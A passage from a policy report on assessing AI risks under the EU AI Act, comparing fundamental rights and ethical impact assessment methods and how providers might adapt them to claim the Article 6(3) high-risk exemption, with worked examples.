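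Later work from the same group, including Novelli, relies less on numbers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two steps but describes the balancing as a qualitative judgement. It proposes that each judgement produce a rule for future cases, with the conditions under which the rule holds. The rule is defeasible, so new information can overturn it. For example, a police force might justify facial recognition by its benefits for public safety, then lose that justification when data show that the system is biased against a minority.

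The newest contribution is *Quantifying values*, a 2026 paper by Sass, Novelli and Zio, which shows that the group is still working on measurement. Gasiola and colleagues cite it among the studies that propose scales or parameters for severity.

Ferrigno and colleagues illustrate their approach with a university that uses AI to allocate scholarships. One design stores minimal data and requires the students' consent, which promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. A second does not require consent, is transparent and selects students by low income, which promotes social assistance and demotes privacy. A third selects by academic performance instead, which promotes merit and demotes privacy. Recording the effects this way avoids invented weights and makes the trade-off visible to the students and to an authority. But "demotes privacy" applies equally to a trivial intrusion and a grave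 one, so a provider would still need to judge severity and probability separately to decide whether the risk is significant.

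## Fundamental rights impact assessments as a method

A record that a system "demotes privacy" does not show how badly or how often it does so. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) can assess both, one right at a time, at least in the fuller versions that legal scholars and human rights organisations have developed. The AI Act already requires some deployers to carry out a FRIA, but they do so after the provider has classified the system as high-risk. A provider that wanted to use the method for the Article 6(3) exemption would first have to adapt it.

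### Who needs a FRIA, and when

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for any system they deploy that is high-risk under Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Other deployers, such as banks and insurers, need one only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

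Article 27 leaves out most private employers. If a city council and a supermarket chain rank job applicants with the same software, only the council needs a FRIA, although a good candidate whom the software ranks too low can miss out on a job at either. Article 27 also excludes systems classified as high-risk because of product-safety law, so a hospital does not need a FRIA for a surgical robot.

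Deployers do not have to carry out a FRIA for a system that its provider has exempted under Article 6(3), even if the provider claimed the exemption wrongly and a FRIA might have exposed the mistake.

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. It must update the information if it thinks something has changed. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The grace period for older models seems to cover deployers too, so a benefits office that buys such a model in 2028 may not need a FRIA until August 2030.

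### What the assessment has to contain

Article 27(1) lists six elements. Here they are with the disability-allowance system as an example:

| Element | What the deployer describes | What a benefits office might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | An official receives a recommendation with every new claim |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years |
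| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their children |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | The system misreads a medical report and a claimant loses the allowance |
| (e) | Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | A doctor checks every recommended refusal |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Payments continue during an appeal, and a named manager handles complaints |

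Only element (d) is directly about harm, and the deployer does not have to rate how likely or severe the harm is. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plans. A deployer could accurately describe a grave risk, submit the paperwork and start using the system the next day without breaching Article 27, though data protection or equality law might still prevent this.

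The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and include a completed template, but it does not have to wait for approval. It may be exempt from notifying if the authority has let the system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

### The AI Office's template

The template is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office published it on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to it. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems, so changes are likely before the final version.

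The draft comes with an explanatory notice on which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for such guidance and for meaningful public consultation on the template.

Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool. Its content matters because many deployers will probably answer only the questions it contains. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which has no scale for severity or probability, so a deployer that wants to know whether a risk is serious may still need another method.

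### How a FRIA overlaps with a data protection impact assessment

A benefits office that processes thousands of medical reports will usually need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR as well. The two duties overlap, but they are not the same:

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data | The deployers that Article 27 covers |
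| What triggers it | Processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | First use of a high-risk system from Annex III |
| Must it judge whether the plan is necessary and proportionate? | Yes | Not expressly |
| What happens if a high risk remains | The controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts | The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, as it would with any result |

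The GDPR is stricter in the last two respects. A DPIA can lead an office to conclude that it does not need to process medical reports with AI, and if a high risk remains unresolved, a regulator becomes involved before anyone is harmed. But a DPIA starts from the processing of personal data, so an office could easily concentrate on security and consent and write little about a child who has to change schools, even though the GDPR's reference to rights and freedoms is broad enough to include that.

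In 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed how the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under the original Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if a DPIA already met some of the obligations, the FRIA was to "complement" it. A deployer could read that as permission to write a short supplement. Under the new wording, the deployer may cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts into it. The new paragraph 5 requires the AI Office's template to allow for both, where relevant.

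This should save work without merging the two assessments, but it also makes it easy to copy too much. For example, a paragraph about encryption is relevant to whether medical data could leak, but not to whether the system misreads the reports.

A Catalan form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, combines the assessments more carefully. The assessor first describes the project, the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, then decides separately whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. The data protection part covers necessity, proportionality, risks to people and the views of the people whose data the organisation will use. The form is 64 pages long, which suggests how much work even a combined assessment takes.

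### Mantelero's model

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed a model that rates likelihood and severity. His *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) adapts it for researchers who apply for EU funding. The Commission's research department published this version with a notice that it is not official EU guidance, and it is separate from the AI Office's template.

The assessor begins with planning and scoping, which involves describing the system and its setting, identifying the people it could affect, and listing the rights at stake. That list can be longer than the product's purpose suggests. Mantelero notes that companion robots in education may affect the right to education but also the rights of the child, freedom of thought, and cultural, religious and linguistic diversity, because of the values the AI conveys to children.

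The next step is to rate each right on the list. The assessor gives it four ratings, each of them low, medium, high or very high:

- **probability**, or how likely the harm is
- **exposure**, or what share of the people concerned it could reach
- **gravity**, or how badly it would interfere with the right
- **effort**, or how hard it would be to overcome or reverse

Probability and exposure together determine the likelihood, and gravity and effort determine the severity. The assessor then combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right. At each stage the assessor looks up the result in a matrix instead of calculating it. The matrix below is invented for illustration, and the example that follows uses it for all three combinations:

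| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

Suppose the benefits office finds that its system threatens three Charter rights. If the system misreads a doctor's report, a claimant can lose social assistance. The system makes more mistakes with reports from doctors who trained abroad, many of whose patients are immigrants, so it may also discriminate. It also processes every claimant's medical file, which puts the right to data protection at risk.

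| Right | Likelihood (probability, exposure) | Severity (gravity, effort) | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Medium (medium, medium) | Very high (very high, high) | High |
| Non-discrimination | High (high, medium) | High (high, high) | High |
| Personal data | Medium (low, very high) | Medium (medium, medium) | Medium |

The office now chooses measures to reduce the risks and rates each right again. It has a doctor check every recommended refusal, which reduces the probability of a wrongful refusal to low, and it keeps paying claimants while they appeal, which reduces both gravity and effort to medium. The risk to social assistance falls from high to low. Unlike Novelli and colleagues' scheme, this model clearly accounts for the payment rule, as a reduction in severity.

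To deal with discrimination, the office collects data on claimants' ethnic origin, tests whether the system makes more errors for some groups, and gets the provider to correct the system. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added to the Act, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The probability of discrimination falls to low and its level of risk to medium. But a leak would reveal claimants' ethnic origin as well as their health, so the gravity of a breach rises to high and the risk to personal data from medium to high.

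### Why there is no overall score

In this example, an overall score would hide the fact that the office had made things worse for data protection. If the office numbered the levels from 1 to 4 and averaged them across the three rights, its score would improve from about 2.7 to 2.0, and it might stop there. Separate ratings would show that it still has work to do on data protection. It could, for instance, replace names with codes, restrict access and delete the ethnic data once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a requires all of these safeguards anyway.

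In *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Rijo (2026) writes that the version for researchers has no numeric scores and does not average across rights. There is a legal reason for this as well as a mathematical one. An office cannot justify the leak of a claimant's medical file by showing that it has become better at avoiding discrimination. Courts sometimes let one right yield to another, but they require a justification for the particular interference, and an average does not provide one.

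Other methods use numerical scores. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) presents FRIAct, which combines a questionnaire with a scoring matrix. The LoanLens scores come from this method, and their averages depend on how the designers spaced the scale. Scores can help a bank that runs hundreds of AI systems decide which to examine first, but the bank could get much the same benefit from Mantelero's model by sorting its systems by the worst level assigned to any right.

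Avoiding arithmetic still leaves some arbitrary choices. In the matrix above, a low likelihood and a very high severity produce a medium risk. A designer who puts severity first would rate that combination "high", and neither rating is logically required. But the choice is visible, and an authority can fix it once for everybody.

The word "low" is a bigger problem because a harm with a probability of 1 in 20 and one with a probability of 1 in a million might both count as low. The assessor also has to decide whether to consider the probability for a single decision or over a whole year. Giving each level of probability a number and a period, such as "less than 1 in 10,000 per claimant per year", would help and would not require putting a number on any right.

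Exposure has a similar weakness because it is a share. If a fault can reach 5 per cent of the people concerned, its exposure is presumably low, but 5 per cent is one person in a group of 20 and 50,000 in a group of a million. The share also depends on which group the assessor counts. If a fault affects all blind claimants and no one else, it may reach only 1 per cent of all claimants, which is low exposure, but 100 per cent of blind claimants, which is very high. For non-discrimination, the second figure is usually more informative, since discrimination often means concentrating harm on a small group.

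### The Catalan trials and the free tool

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) has tried the model on systems in several areas of Annex III. One system assesses learning outcomes and predicts which students are at risk of dropping out. This system is a good test of whether rights need separate ratings. A correct prediction may promote a student's right to education by bringing help in time. But the system may monitor every student closely to make its predictions, and may be wrong more often about students who work in the evenings and log in at odd hours. A university that judged the system only by how many students stayed on would miss both the close monitoring and the uneven error rates.

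APDCAT has since turned the model into software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and rates four risk indicators for each affected right. The software is free, which helps small deployers, but finding out what to enter is a larger burden than the price would have been. The program can look up a level in a matrix, but the university still has to find out how often the predictions are wrong for evening workers.

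### HUDERIA and a guide for public bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024 to support the Council's Framework Convention on AI. The method has four parts, and states and companies can choose whether to use it.

The first step is a context-based risk analysis, in which the assessor looks for features of an AI system's area of use, design, data or planned deployment that tend to make the system dangerous. The aim is to decide early whether the system needs a fuller assessment and whether AI is a suitable solution at all. The second step is stakeholder engagement, in which the assessor identifies who might be affected and involves them in a way that suits their situation. The risk and impact assessment then considers the scale,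 scope, reversibility and probability of each potential harm. Finally, a mitigation plan sets out how to avoid or reduce the harms and how to give people a remedy for those that still occur.

Much of this resembles Mantelero's model, whose gravity, exposure and effort correspond roughly to HUDERIA's scale, scope and reversibility. HUDERIA also includes effects on democracy and the rule of law, which Article 6(3), as worded, covers only through the rights of particular people. Its main addition is the weight it puts on stakeholder engagement, whereas Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult anyone. In the disability-allowance case, an advice centre might know that one clinic still sends handwritten reports. The provider could run 300 tests on typed reports without an error and never find that out.

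HUDERIA's early screening is also useful because it lets an assessor stop if the context gives no cause for concern. Under Mantelero's method, the assessor has to list the rights and rate each one before learning that a system is harmless. But a provider who consults too few people, or the wrong ones, may stop too soon.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is more practical. It divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire, to which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed. The guide is mainly for the public authorities that Article 27 binds, but any organisation can use it.

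For a benefits office with no human rights lawyer, such a guide is probably the best place to start. HUDERIA applies to any AI system in any country that adopts it, so the office would have to work out which parts satisfy Article 27. Mantelero's 2026 version is written for researchers and the experts who review their projects, but the office could borrow its second questionnaire, which is for the reviewers. An official who has spent months planning a system is not the ideal person to judge whether its risks are acceptable, and a colleague with separate questions might notice what the official took for granted.

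### Adapting a FRIA to decide the exemption

None of these methods was designed to tell a provider whether Article 6(3) exempts its system, although HUDERIA's screening step comes close. Article 27(2) of the Act lets deployers rely on impact assessments carried out by providers. Could a provider carry one out earlier and use it to show that a listed system poses no significant risk?

As with Novelli and colleagues' method, the result would matter only if the Court of Justice or the final guidelines required a provider to show that no significant risk remains. Even then, it could not exempt a system that profiles people.

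Recital 22 of the 2026 amendment does not settle whether a system is exempt once it meets the conditions or must also pose no significant risk. It places exempted systems outside the high-risk class "under certain conditions where they do not pose a significant risk", which is consistent with either reading.

If a risk assessment is necessary, the provider needs a cut-off for the exemption. A simple rule would deny the exemption if the risk to any right is high or very high. This follows from not combining the risks into an overall score, since a low risk to privacy cannot make up for a high risk of discrimination. However, the more rights a provider examines, the more likely it is to find one above the cut-off, so a careful provider might lose an exemption that a careless one keeps. To prevent this, the Commission could publish a minimum list of rights to examine for each use in Annex III.

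The method would also need a rule for which protective measures count. In the disability-allowance example, the risk to social assistance falls from high to low once the assessment counts the doctor's check and the payment rule. Both measures depend on the benefits office, and the provider cannot make the office hire doctors. The provider should therefore count only what it has built into the product, such as a function that refuses to process handwritten reports. This fits the Commission's view that having a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

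Another difficulty is that a provider has to assess the system before it knows who will use it. A prejudiced recruiter using the interview scheduler, for example, might turn down a candidate who asks for a sign-language interpreter, and the candidate would find that hard to prove or reverse. The provider might rate gravity as high, effort as very high and probability as low. But exposure would be low at an ordinary employer, where few candidates make such requests, and very high at an agency that specialises in finding work for disabled people, where most do.

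| Assumed context | Likelihood | Severity | Risk to non-discrimination | Exempt if the cut-off is "high"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employer | Low | Very high | Medium | Yes |
| Specialist agency | Medium | Very high | High | No |

The product is identical in both rows. A provider that assumed only the first context would get its exemption and could then sell to the agency. It would be safer to assess the most vulnerable group the intended purpose covers, or to exclude specialist agencies clearly and consistently from that purpose. The result in the first row also depends on counting all candidates. If the provider counted only disabled candidates, exposure would be very high at the ordinary employer too, and the provider would lose the exemption. Rules for an adapted FRIA would have to specify which group to count, because otherwise the provider could pick the one that gave it the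 better result.

The provider also lacks information that deployers have. It knows the error rate in its own tests, but not how many of the benefits office's claimants have no other income or how many files an official there handles in a day. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider to give deployers information about the system's risks, which the deployer must take into account in its FRIA. Deployers have to tell the provider little before launch. A provider could interview a few likely customers, or publish its assumptions so that customers can object if they are wrong.

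From December 2027, market surveillance authorities will receive completed templates from deployers across the EU, and they could publish summaries of the harms that deployers identified for each use. A company designing a new tool for benefits offices would then have a better basis for identifying possible harms than its own imagination. The summaries would contain little about private recruitment, since most employers do not have to submit a template.

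### Is the adaptation worth it?

The main argument for an adapted FRIA is that it would catch harms that the four conditions do not cover, such as the scheduler revealing people's disabilities or the accreditation tool having trouble with unusual names. An assessor required to consider non-discrimination would have a reason to ask about both.

A fundamental rights impact assessment would also leave a better record. If an authority later doubts the exemption, it can see which harms the provider considered and which the provider rated wrongly. A common scale would make it harder for the provider to pick a method that suits its product, the "risk hacking" that worries Gasiola and colleagues. Sirpa Rautio, the director of FRA, says assessing risks to fundamental rights is "good practice and good for business" because it builds trust and gives companies legal certainty.

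The business case is weaker for an exempt tool, though. One assessment by the provider could save hundreds of deployers from starting from scratch, but deployers of an exempt system do not have to carry out FRIAs, so the provider would be paying for an assessment its customers have no use for. For a small company that sells software for removing duplicate applications, completing a 64-page form could cost more than the risk justifies. The exemption exists to spare such companies, and the 2026 amendment also simplified their registration, although they must still document their assessment.

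Another obstacle is that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically (FRA, 2025). Requiring more assessments would not teach them how, but it might create a market for consultants who fill in the forms.

The most serious objection is that assessment becomes box-ticking. A provider can quickly rate the risk to every Charter right as "low". It has a financial reason to do so, and an authority may never ask to see the result. Deployers face a milder temptation, since they often start a FRIA after choosing a supplier and can now copy passages from a DPIA, but their results go to an authority automatically.

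The objection is a good reason not to rely on a form alone, but a weaker reason to have no assessment, because a provider can also tick the box beside "narrow procedural task" without thinking. Answers are hard to fake when they require evidence that somebody else can check. If the provider of the accreditation tool rates the probability of a wrong "not confirmed" as low, it should have to report how many names it tested, how many had unusual spellings, and how many the tool failed to match.

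A two-stage assessment would reduce the work. In the first stage, the provider would name the worst realistic harm to each right on the Commission's minimum list, assuming the most vulnerable group of users, and rate only its severity. In the second, it would assess probability and exposure, but only for harms of high or very high severity. For the tool that files applications by vacancy and marks exact duplicates, the assessment might take a day and fill two pages. The provider of the scheduler would have to continue to the second stage, and would soon find that it could avoid most of the problem by sending requests for an interpreter to the person who books the room instead of the recruiter.

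## Adapting ethical impact assessments

A fundamental rights assessment begins with a list of rights, so it can miss harms that those rights don't cover. Officials who use the disability-allowance system might, for example, come to trust it so much that they stop reading medical reports. If the system is accurate, no claimant loses money and nobody's rights are infringed. But after five years the office may have nobody left who can judge a difficult report without the system, and the officials may have lost the part of the job they were proud of. An ethical impact assessment starts from values such as autonomy, fairness and well-being, so it can include such losses.

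The main difficulty in using an ethical impact assessment to classify a system under the AI Act is its breadth. *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), a framework from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an ethical impact as one that affects human rights, benefits and harms, fairness, well-being or "the social good". Article 6(3) of the Act concerns only harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider using an ethical assessment therefore has to pick out the risks that Article 6(3) covers, and then judge whether they are significant.

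### Five instruments and what became of them

CEN's framework, CWA 17145-2, came out of SATORI, an EU-funded research project, and covers research of any kind, not only AI. Interested organisations drafted it as a workshop agreement, so it is not an official European standard. CEN confirmed it in June 2023 instead of withdrawing it. RiskGONE (2024), a project on the risks of nanomaterials, uses the same kind of opening questionnaire in its guidelines.

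The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up, produced the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the first of the five written for AI. The list turns seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability, into questions that a company answers about its own system. According to the Commission, more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot. The group then shortened the list and used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation. The seven requirements have had more influence than the questionnaire. Recital 27 of the AI Act refers to them as non-binding principles, and under Article 95, voluntary codes of conduct may include elements of the group's ethics guidelines.

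*capAI*, by Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), is a procedure for checking that a high-risk system meets the requirements of the AI Act. They wrote it for the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained no exemption for listed systems, and last revised it in July 2022, almost two years before the Act became law. Providers now have newer material, including CEN-CENELEC's technical report on assessment methods, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and a guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency.

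UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for public officials who buy AI systems. UNESCO has piloted the assessment, which puts into practice a recommendation on AI ethics that the organisation's 193 member states adopted in 2021. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is the newest of the five and is an international standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It offers guidance and is not a harmonised European standard, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.

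| Instrument | Who completes it, and when | What they answer | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWA 17145-2 (CEN) | A research team, administrator or consultant, starting with the project proposal | Nine screening questions, then a fuller study if these reveal an issue | Design changes and recommendations, with an independent audit |
| ALTAI (High-Level Expert Group on AI) | A mixed team of developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff | Questions under seven requirements | A picture of missing safeguards, without a score or a pass mark |
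| capAI (Floridi and colleagues) | Four named roles at the provider, from design to retirement | 40 items, each with supporting information | An internal protocol, a datasheet for the EU database and an optional public scorecard |
| Ethical Impact Assessment (UNESCO) | Public buyers and their suppliers, from before the tender until after launch | Whether AI is needed at all, then the safeguards and effects under each principle | Ratings of each good and bad effect, preferably published |
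| ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO) | Any organisation, throughout the system's life | Foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and society | A documented assessment, repeated when circumstances change |

*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) found 38 AI impact assessments among 181 documents and compared their purpose, scope, organisational setting, expected issues, timing, methods, transparency and challenges. The assessments had some features in common, but the field had not yet agreed on content, structure or implementation. The review also described a baseline process that a regulator could use to judge a company's own approach.

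Their main conclusion was that these assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. This is a reason to be cautious about using one as a legal test, because a provider needs an answer on whether its system is exempt, and a discussion can be worthwhile even if the participants never agree.

### Why their thresholds do not fit the legal one

CEN's framework opens with a threshold analysis, a short questionnaire that shows whether a project needs a full ethical assessment. Its nine questions cover topics such as personal data, social justice, the environment and military use. The assessor answers each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means "very unlikely and/or very low potential severity" and 5 means very likely and/or very high potential severity. Because one number represents both probability and severity, a 3 could mean a likely but minor harm or an unlikely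 but severe one, and a reader of the completed form could not tell which.

The scores help determine the size of the full assessment. It is small if the project raises one or two issues and at least one scores 2, medium if there are three or four and at least one scores 3 or 4, and large if there are five or more and at least one scores 4 or 5. A system with a single issue that scores 5, such as wrongly cutting off a family's income, fits none of these categories. This gap matters little in CEN's framework, which uses the sizes to plan staff and budgets, but it would be a serious fault in a legal test because the number of issues is a poor guide to how bad the worst one is.

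UNESCO asks the team to give each negative effect separate ratings for gravity, remediability and likelihood, each on a four-level scale, and to describe whom it affects and for how long. The gravity scale, with levels such as "serious" and "critical", is essentially the one from Leslie and colleagues. The likelihood scale is much weaker because it defines "high" as "probable" and "medium" as "possible", so two teams could agree on an error rate and still choose different levels. UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". It asks them to describe extreme cases in which they would stop the system at once, but it gives no general cut-off.

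ISO's vocabulary is closest to the Act's. In the January 2025 final draft of its standard, ISO defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have "a significant adverse impact" on individuals, groups or societies. But each organisation sets its own threshold, and its "risk appetite" can help shape the process. An organisation may also reserve full assessments for the systems it considers "high-risk", if it documents how it defines the term. A company could easily end up with an internal list of high-risk systems that differs from the Act's, and its staff could confuse the two.

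The other two instruments help even less with setting a threshold. ALTAI asks whether the company has defined risk levels for each use but doesn't propose any. Floridi and colleagues' scorecard includes an overall risk score, which Mantelero's model avoids.

### From values to a legal test

A provider could still use one of these instruments as raw material. It would have to make five changes:

1. Link each value to a Charter right, or to health or safety.
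2. Replace general questions about the system with questions about a particular output in a stated use.
3. Add a severity scale.
4. Set a cut-off for significance.
5. Require evidence for each answer.

The first change does most of the narrowing. Applied to ALTAI's seven requirements, it might look like this:

| ALTAI requirement | Possible link to Article 6(3) | Example of what remains outside |
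|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Dignity, integrity of the person or freedom of thought, depending on the effect | Officials who find their work duller |
| Technical robustness and safety | Health and safety, and any right that an error would affect | A breakdown that only wastes the company's time |
| Privacy and data governance | Private life and personal data | Poor management of data about machines |
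| Transparency | None by itself, but it can affect the right to an effective remedy | Missing documentation that affects nobody |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination, and the rights of children and disabled people | A price that seems unfair but treats every group alike |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fair working conditions, or health if pollution makes people ill | Carbon emissions that nobody can trace to an injured person |
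| Accountability | The right to an effective remedy | The lack of an internal ethics board |

Transparency and accountability are mostly safeguards, not interests that a person can lose. A tool that gives no reasons for its results may not injure anyone directly, but the lack of reasons makes other harms harder to notice and reverse. An assessor should therefore consider it when rating those harms, rather than list it as a separate harm and count the same problem twice.

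Effects that fall outside the legal test are still worth recording in a separate list, so that the provider can return to them when circumstances change. The benefits officials' loss of skills, for example, does not affect any claimant's rights while the system works, but it would matter a great deal if the system failed and claimants had to wait months for someone to read their reports.

The second change is necessary because many of the questions are about the organisation rather than the system. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) describes ALTAI as a self-assessment of both AI systems and the governance around them. A company can have an excellent training programme and a complaints office and still have a system that ranks people badly. Article 6(3) is about the risk the system poses, so the assessor needs to know how a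 wrong output would affect people.

capAI is a better starting point for evidence than ALTAI. Floridi and colleagues specify the supporting information each item needs and who must supply it. A data scientist, for example, has to identify patterns of failure and report how the model performs on protected attributes such as ethnic origin. But many other items require only a "short description", which a project manager can write without having tested anything.

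The expert group advises companies to carry out a fundamental rights assessment before they start on ALTAI. A provider with time for only one should therefore do the rights assessment, perhaps adding a few ethical questions to widen the search for harms.

### One ALTAI question, adapted

Under human agency, ALTAI includes a question on whether the system could affect human autonomy by making its users rely on it too much, and a follow-up on procedures to prevent this. The Commission would exempt the tool that checks applicants' professional accreditations against official registers. Its provider could answer ALTAI's questions with "possibly, but we train our users" and move on to the next question.

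The five changes make that answer inadequate:

| Change | Result for the accreditation tool |
|---|---|
| Link to a right | Could over-reliance cost a qualified person a job (the right to engage in work), and is this likelier for some ethnic groups (non-discrimination)? |
| Output and use | Do recruiters at law firms treat a wrong "not confirmed" as final? |
| Severity | "Serious" on UNESCO's gravity scale, with low remediability because the candidate may never learn the reason |
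| Cut-off | No group's chance of losing out in this way may exceed 1 in 500 |
| Evidence | Error rates for different kinds of name, and the share of "not confirmed" results that recruiters investigate |

The original question concerns the autonomy of the end-user, who is the recruiter. Linking the question to a right shifts its focus to the candidate, who does not use the software but is the one who misses out on the job.

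Suppose the provider tests the tool on 2,000 lawyers who are all on the register, 400 of whom have names with unusual spellings. It wrongly returns "not confirmed" for 4 of the 1,600 lawyers with common names (0.25 per cent) and 20 of the 400 others (5 per cent). In a trial, recruiters investigate 70 per cent of "not confirmed" results and accept the remaining 30 per cent. If they investigate both groups equally often and always find the right entry when they look, the chance that a qualified candidate loses out is:

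- common names: 0.25% × 0.3 = 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300
- unusual names: 5% × 0.3 = 1.5%, or about 1 in 67

If one candidate in 20 has an unusual name, the average risk is about 0.15 per cent, or 1 in 680. A provider reporting only this average would meet the cut-off of 1 in 500, although candidates with unusual names face a risk more than seven times the cut-off. A stricter assessor would leave out the recruiters' checks, which the provider doesn't control, and use the full 5 per cent for that group.

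To fix this, the provider could make the tool display the closest entries in the register whenever it finds no exact match, then repeat the test. As with an adapted FRIA, the result would affect the exemption only if a court required proof that no significant risk remains.

The cut-off of 1 in 500 is invented. Neither the Act nor any of the five instruments gives a figure, and choosing one involves judging how much harm is tolerable, which testing can't settle. The provider should at least choose the figure before it sees the results, so that it can't pick one the results happen to meet. It would be better still if the Commission set a figure for each kind of use.

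### Are ethical assessments useful or only for show?

Supporters argue that ethical assessment identifies harms that the law misses. Floridi and colleagues write that decisions by AI systems may deserve scrutiny even when they are legal, and that legislation can fall behind in fast-moving fields. UNESCO's assessors also consider the families of the people directly affected, and effects that build up slowly, such as a change in a community's digital skills.

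Harms found through an ethical impact assessment are relevant to Article 6(3) only if they affect someone's health, safety or rights. Ethical questions are therefore more useful for finding possible harms than for deciding which ones count. A team that looks only for breaches of familiar rights may stop at privacy and discrimination. If it first asks who might be worse off, it may think of a candidate whose name is spelled differently in the register, and it can then look for the relevant right.

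The other main argument for these assessments is that they start early. CEN wants the threshold analysis done while researchers are still writing the project proposal. One of UNESCO's first questions is whether an option without algorithms could achieve the same goal. In Horizon Europe's *Ethics Issues table*, applicants for EU research funding must state whether their activity involves AI. If it does, they must explain any ethical concerns related to human rights and values, and how they will address them. Changes take less time at this stage. A designer can decide in an afternoon that interpreter requests will go to the person who books the room, whereas a company that already has hundreds of customers may need months to change the same feature.

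An early ethical assessment has to rely on guesses, because there is no system to test yet and so no measured error rate. ISO's draft advises organisations to consider a new assessment when the intended use, the data, the performance or the operating environment changes. A provider using an ethical assessment for the exemption would need to repeat it shortly before launch, using test results instead of guesses.

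Critics object that ethical values are too vague to test. The expert group asks whether a company considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, whether it consulted the affected communities, and whether it measures the result. These are good questions, but a company could answer yes to all three and still have chosen a definition that makes its product look good. Supporters can fairly reply that "significant risk of harm" is vague too. Linking values to rights makes them more precise as well as legally relevant, because courts have spent decades working out what non-discrimination and privacy require and have no comparable body of decisions on "the social good".

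Floridi and colleagues warn against "ethics shopping", in which a company picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", in which it makes unfounded claims to look more ethical than it is. To prevent these, they propose an audit by someone independent of the company's daily management, against a baseline fixed in advance. But the company defines its own values in the first item of capAI, and the public scorecard is optional. A company could therefore complete all 40 items using principles it chose to justify its existing practices. The baseline has to come from outside the company, and the Charter can provide it for the legal question.

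The instruments are also voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can ignore them. Buyers can partly change that. UNESCO suggests that public bodies send its questions to bidders, use the answers to help choose a supplier, and write the necessary safeguards into the contract. A benefits office could demand error rates for different groups of claimants and make them a term of the contract, which would give the supplier a reason to answer truthfully. This works less well for recruitment software, because a private employer has less reason to ask about the candidates it rejects.

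CEN also recommends that an independent body review any threshold analysis that finds no ethical issues. A negative result most needs a second opinion because it saves the assessor money. This safeguard would suit the AI Act's exemption particularly well, since a provider that claims the exemption can start selling without anyone else having read its reasons.

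## Testing what outputs do to people and decisions

An independent reviewer can find gaps in a provider's reasoning but cannot supply facts that nobody has measured. The two most important things to measure are how often outputs are wrong, and for whom, and how much they change people's decisions. A provider needs both measurements because a wrong output does little damage if everyone ignores it, and even an accurate one can lead an official to skip the rest of a file.

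### How often outputs are wrong, and for whom

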